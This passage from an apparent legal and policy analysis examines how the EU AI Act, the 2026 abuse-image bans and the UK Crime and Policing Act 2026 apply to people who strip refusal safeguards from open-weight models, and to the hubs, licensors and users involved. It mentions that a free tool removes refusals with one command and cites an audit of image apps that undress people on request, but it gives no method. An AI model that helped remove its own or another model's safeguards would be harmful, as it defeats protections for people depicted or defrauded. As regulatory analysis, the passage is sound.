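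The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act. The Commission could therefore argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model makes whoever does it a provider. It seems unlikely to, because it has told the many people who adapt models for ordinary work that they will become providers only in exceptional cases.

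Becoming a provider might not change much for an editor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an editor's duties normally cover only the documentation, training data and copyright policy for the modification. An editor could remove a model's refusals, document in detail how they did it, and still comply fully. Only an editor who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

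The AI Act does not apply to removing a model's safeguards in private for research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption protects the academics and companies who test whether safeguards hold.

### Bans on systems that make abuse images

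Lawmakers have gone further with sexual images. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's first proposal for the July amendments did not change the AI Act's list of banned practices, but groups in the European Parliament and several governments then pressed for additions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans take effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* confirms.

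A supplier breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation lists refusal training and filtering of training data as examples of safeguards. Suppliers are also expected to correct reported misuse, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on how they distribute the system, such as through open-source release.

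The developer's responsibility therefore depends largely on whether abliteration is a "significant technical modification". If changing the weights is enough, a developer who trained a model to refuse is not responsible for what strangers do to it. But if "significant" refers to effort, abliteration may not qualify when a free program can do it with one command. Each improvement in the tools would then increase the developer's responsibility for models it can no longer change. The first reading seems more natural, because the regulation contrasts modification with getting around a safeguard in ordinary use, but a court may have to decide.

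The bans could apply directly to a person who removes an image generator's safeguards and publishes the result, regardless of the computing power they used. That person has at least two defences. The Act treats a model separately from a system built on it, so they could argue that a file of weights is only a model, not a system. The Act also defines supplying the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, even if the product is free, and a hobbyist could argue that they weren't engaged in one. Most language models produce only text, and removing the safeguards from one of these probably falls outside both bans.

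The United Kingdom uses criminal law, and its main offence has no computing threshold. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing" for creating images of child sexual abuse. The word "adapt" clearly covers people who edit someone else's model. When the government announced the measure, Parent Zone's *New laws to clamp down on AI-generated sexual abuse* said it would also cover possessing or distributing such tools, with up to five years in prison.

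In late August, the government's online text, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026), still listed section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The law firm Kingsley Napley had written in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April and would take effect on 29 June.

A related offence, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers people who make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for producing fake intimate images. The law firm DWF lists measures on image generators among the changes already in force (*Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*). Both offences depend on what the tool is for, so neither applies to a model that someone modified to discuss malware, which is not an image generator.

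Anonymity is a bigger problem for regulators than for the police. Detectives investigating child abuse can obtain account records from a host and ask foreign police for help, and they often have reason to. A market regulator would find it much harder to justify that effort to trace a pseudonymous hobbyist abroad who failed to publish a training summary.

### What licences can do

A developer may also try to control editing through the licence that comes with the weights. Permissive licences, such as the Apache 2.0 licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, let people modify and share the model for almost any purpose. Other licences prohibit certain uses, but some of the website operators that Lin and colleagues studied ignored such terms.

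A developer could write a licence that forbids removing a model's refusals. In the EU, the developer might then lose the AI Act's open-source exemption, which requires a licence that allows modification. This gives smaller developers a mild reason to allow the removal of refusals. The reason doesn't apply to developers of systemic-risk models, who can't get the exemption anyway.

The licence's ban would be hard to enforce. Normally only the developer can sue, and it must first identify the person responsible, who may live abroad and have few assets. Someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to the licence. Copyright might still bind that person, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates them. A developer that wants one upload removed will do better to complain to the hub, where it can simply cite the licence.

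### Hosts

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, protects a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The host must give people a way to report such content, but it has no general duty to search for it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks of their services and submit to audits, but a hub used mainly by programmers may never reach that size.

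A host's legal duty to remove content depends on whether the content is illegal. A language model stripped of its safeguards has lawful uses, and if no law forbids publishing it, a report that it answers questions about explosives doesn't oblige the host to delete it, though the host may do so under its own policy. This leaves a large gap between the law and the access view, whose supporters want distributors to act against models that are lawful to publish.

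The legal position for image tools will change in December. Hugging Face also hosts applications, called Spaces, that let visitors use a model without downloading it. In the summer of 2026, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, examined Spaces that edit pictures. Its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that seven of the nine leading models it tested undressed a person in a picture on request, although Hugging Face's policy forbids such images. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation of the results. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those asked to undress or sexualise a person.

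A running application looks much more like an AI "system" than a file of weights does, so the new ban should apply more easily to it. It is less clear whether the hub or the person who built the Space would be responsible. In August AI Forensics described a prototype that finds such Spaces automatically. The regulation uses the state of the art as its standard for safeguards, so a working detector would make it harder for any operator to claim it could not reasonably have noticed them.

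The UK's official *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a narrower offence, for people who provide, maintain or moderate online services that others use to share child sexual abuse images. It is aimed at websites devoted to abuse rather than general hubs that host language models with their safeguards removed.

A national regulator can reach a foreign host only if the host has staff, assets or customers in the country. A hub with none of these could host the models that other hubs delete.

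### Users

Few of these rules apply to a person who runs a model at home. The EU's new bans cover use only when a "deployer" uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The EU also states that using a system that lacks adequate safeguards is not a breach if the purpose is lawful. The Act therefore does not prohibit keeping a stripped model on a laptop or using one for lawful security research.

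Criminal law fills much of the gap. The regulation leaves prosecutors free to apply national law to the same conduct, and fraud or the production of abuse images is a crime whichever tool the offender used. Supporters of the use view think the law should work this way. The weakness of this approach is that police usually start investigating only after someone has been harmed. The UK's approach to abuse-image tools is an exception, because if possession is an offence, police who find such a tool on a seized laptop can act without proving that its owner used it.

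### An anonymous upload

Suppose a person in an unknown country strips the safeguards from an 8-billion-parameter text model and uploads it to a hub under a pseudonym. Ten other accounts publish compressed copies. Someone in France installs one and uses it to write phishing emails.

The original developer has broken no rule, as long as it published its training summary and has a copyright policy. The uploader used too little computing to count as a provider, and the model makes no images. The ten accounts that compressed the model are even further from the threshold, because compression normally involves no training. The hub can delete all eleven files or leave them up. Only the person in France has clearly broken the law, by committing fraud.

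The uploader's anonymity hardly matters in this case, because even if they published their name and address, the AI Act would place no duty on them that the Commission could enforce. Hubs could identify users better, but this would achieve little without a rule that applies to the uploader.

The outcome is different if the file is an image generator adapted to produce child abuse material and it is uploaded after the EU bans and the UK offence take effect.

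| Party | Stripped text model | Generator of child abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | No duty over the edited copy | Possibly a duty to correct the fault, if people can cause it without significant modification |
| Uploader | No duty under the AI Act | The UK offence if within its reach, and perhaps the EU ban |
| Accounts that copy it | No duty under the AI Act | Perhaps the EU ban, if they supply the market |
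| Hub | Free to keep or delete it | Must act once it knows |
| Home user | Liable for the fraud | Liable under criminal law for making the images |

The right-hand column contains duties to enforce, but anonymity makes enforcement difficult. The police would need the hub's records, which might lead only to a throwaway email address. Even if they found and prosecuted the uploader, the ten copies would stay online, and no host would have to act until it learned of the copies on its own site.

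A company that sells access to a stripped model would be much easier to find, because it has customers, a bank account and usually an office. But if its model produces only text, none of the duties described here would require it to refuse a request or check who is asking. The customer checks that Hadley proposes for inference providers would help fill that gap, and authorities could enforce them without identifying anonymous people.

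Prosecuting the fraud in France would need no new law. Investigators would follow the stolen money, and a court could convict the sender without learning that a language model wrote the emails.
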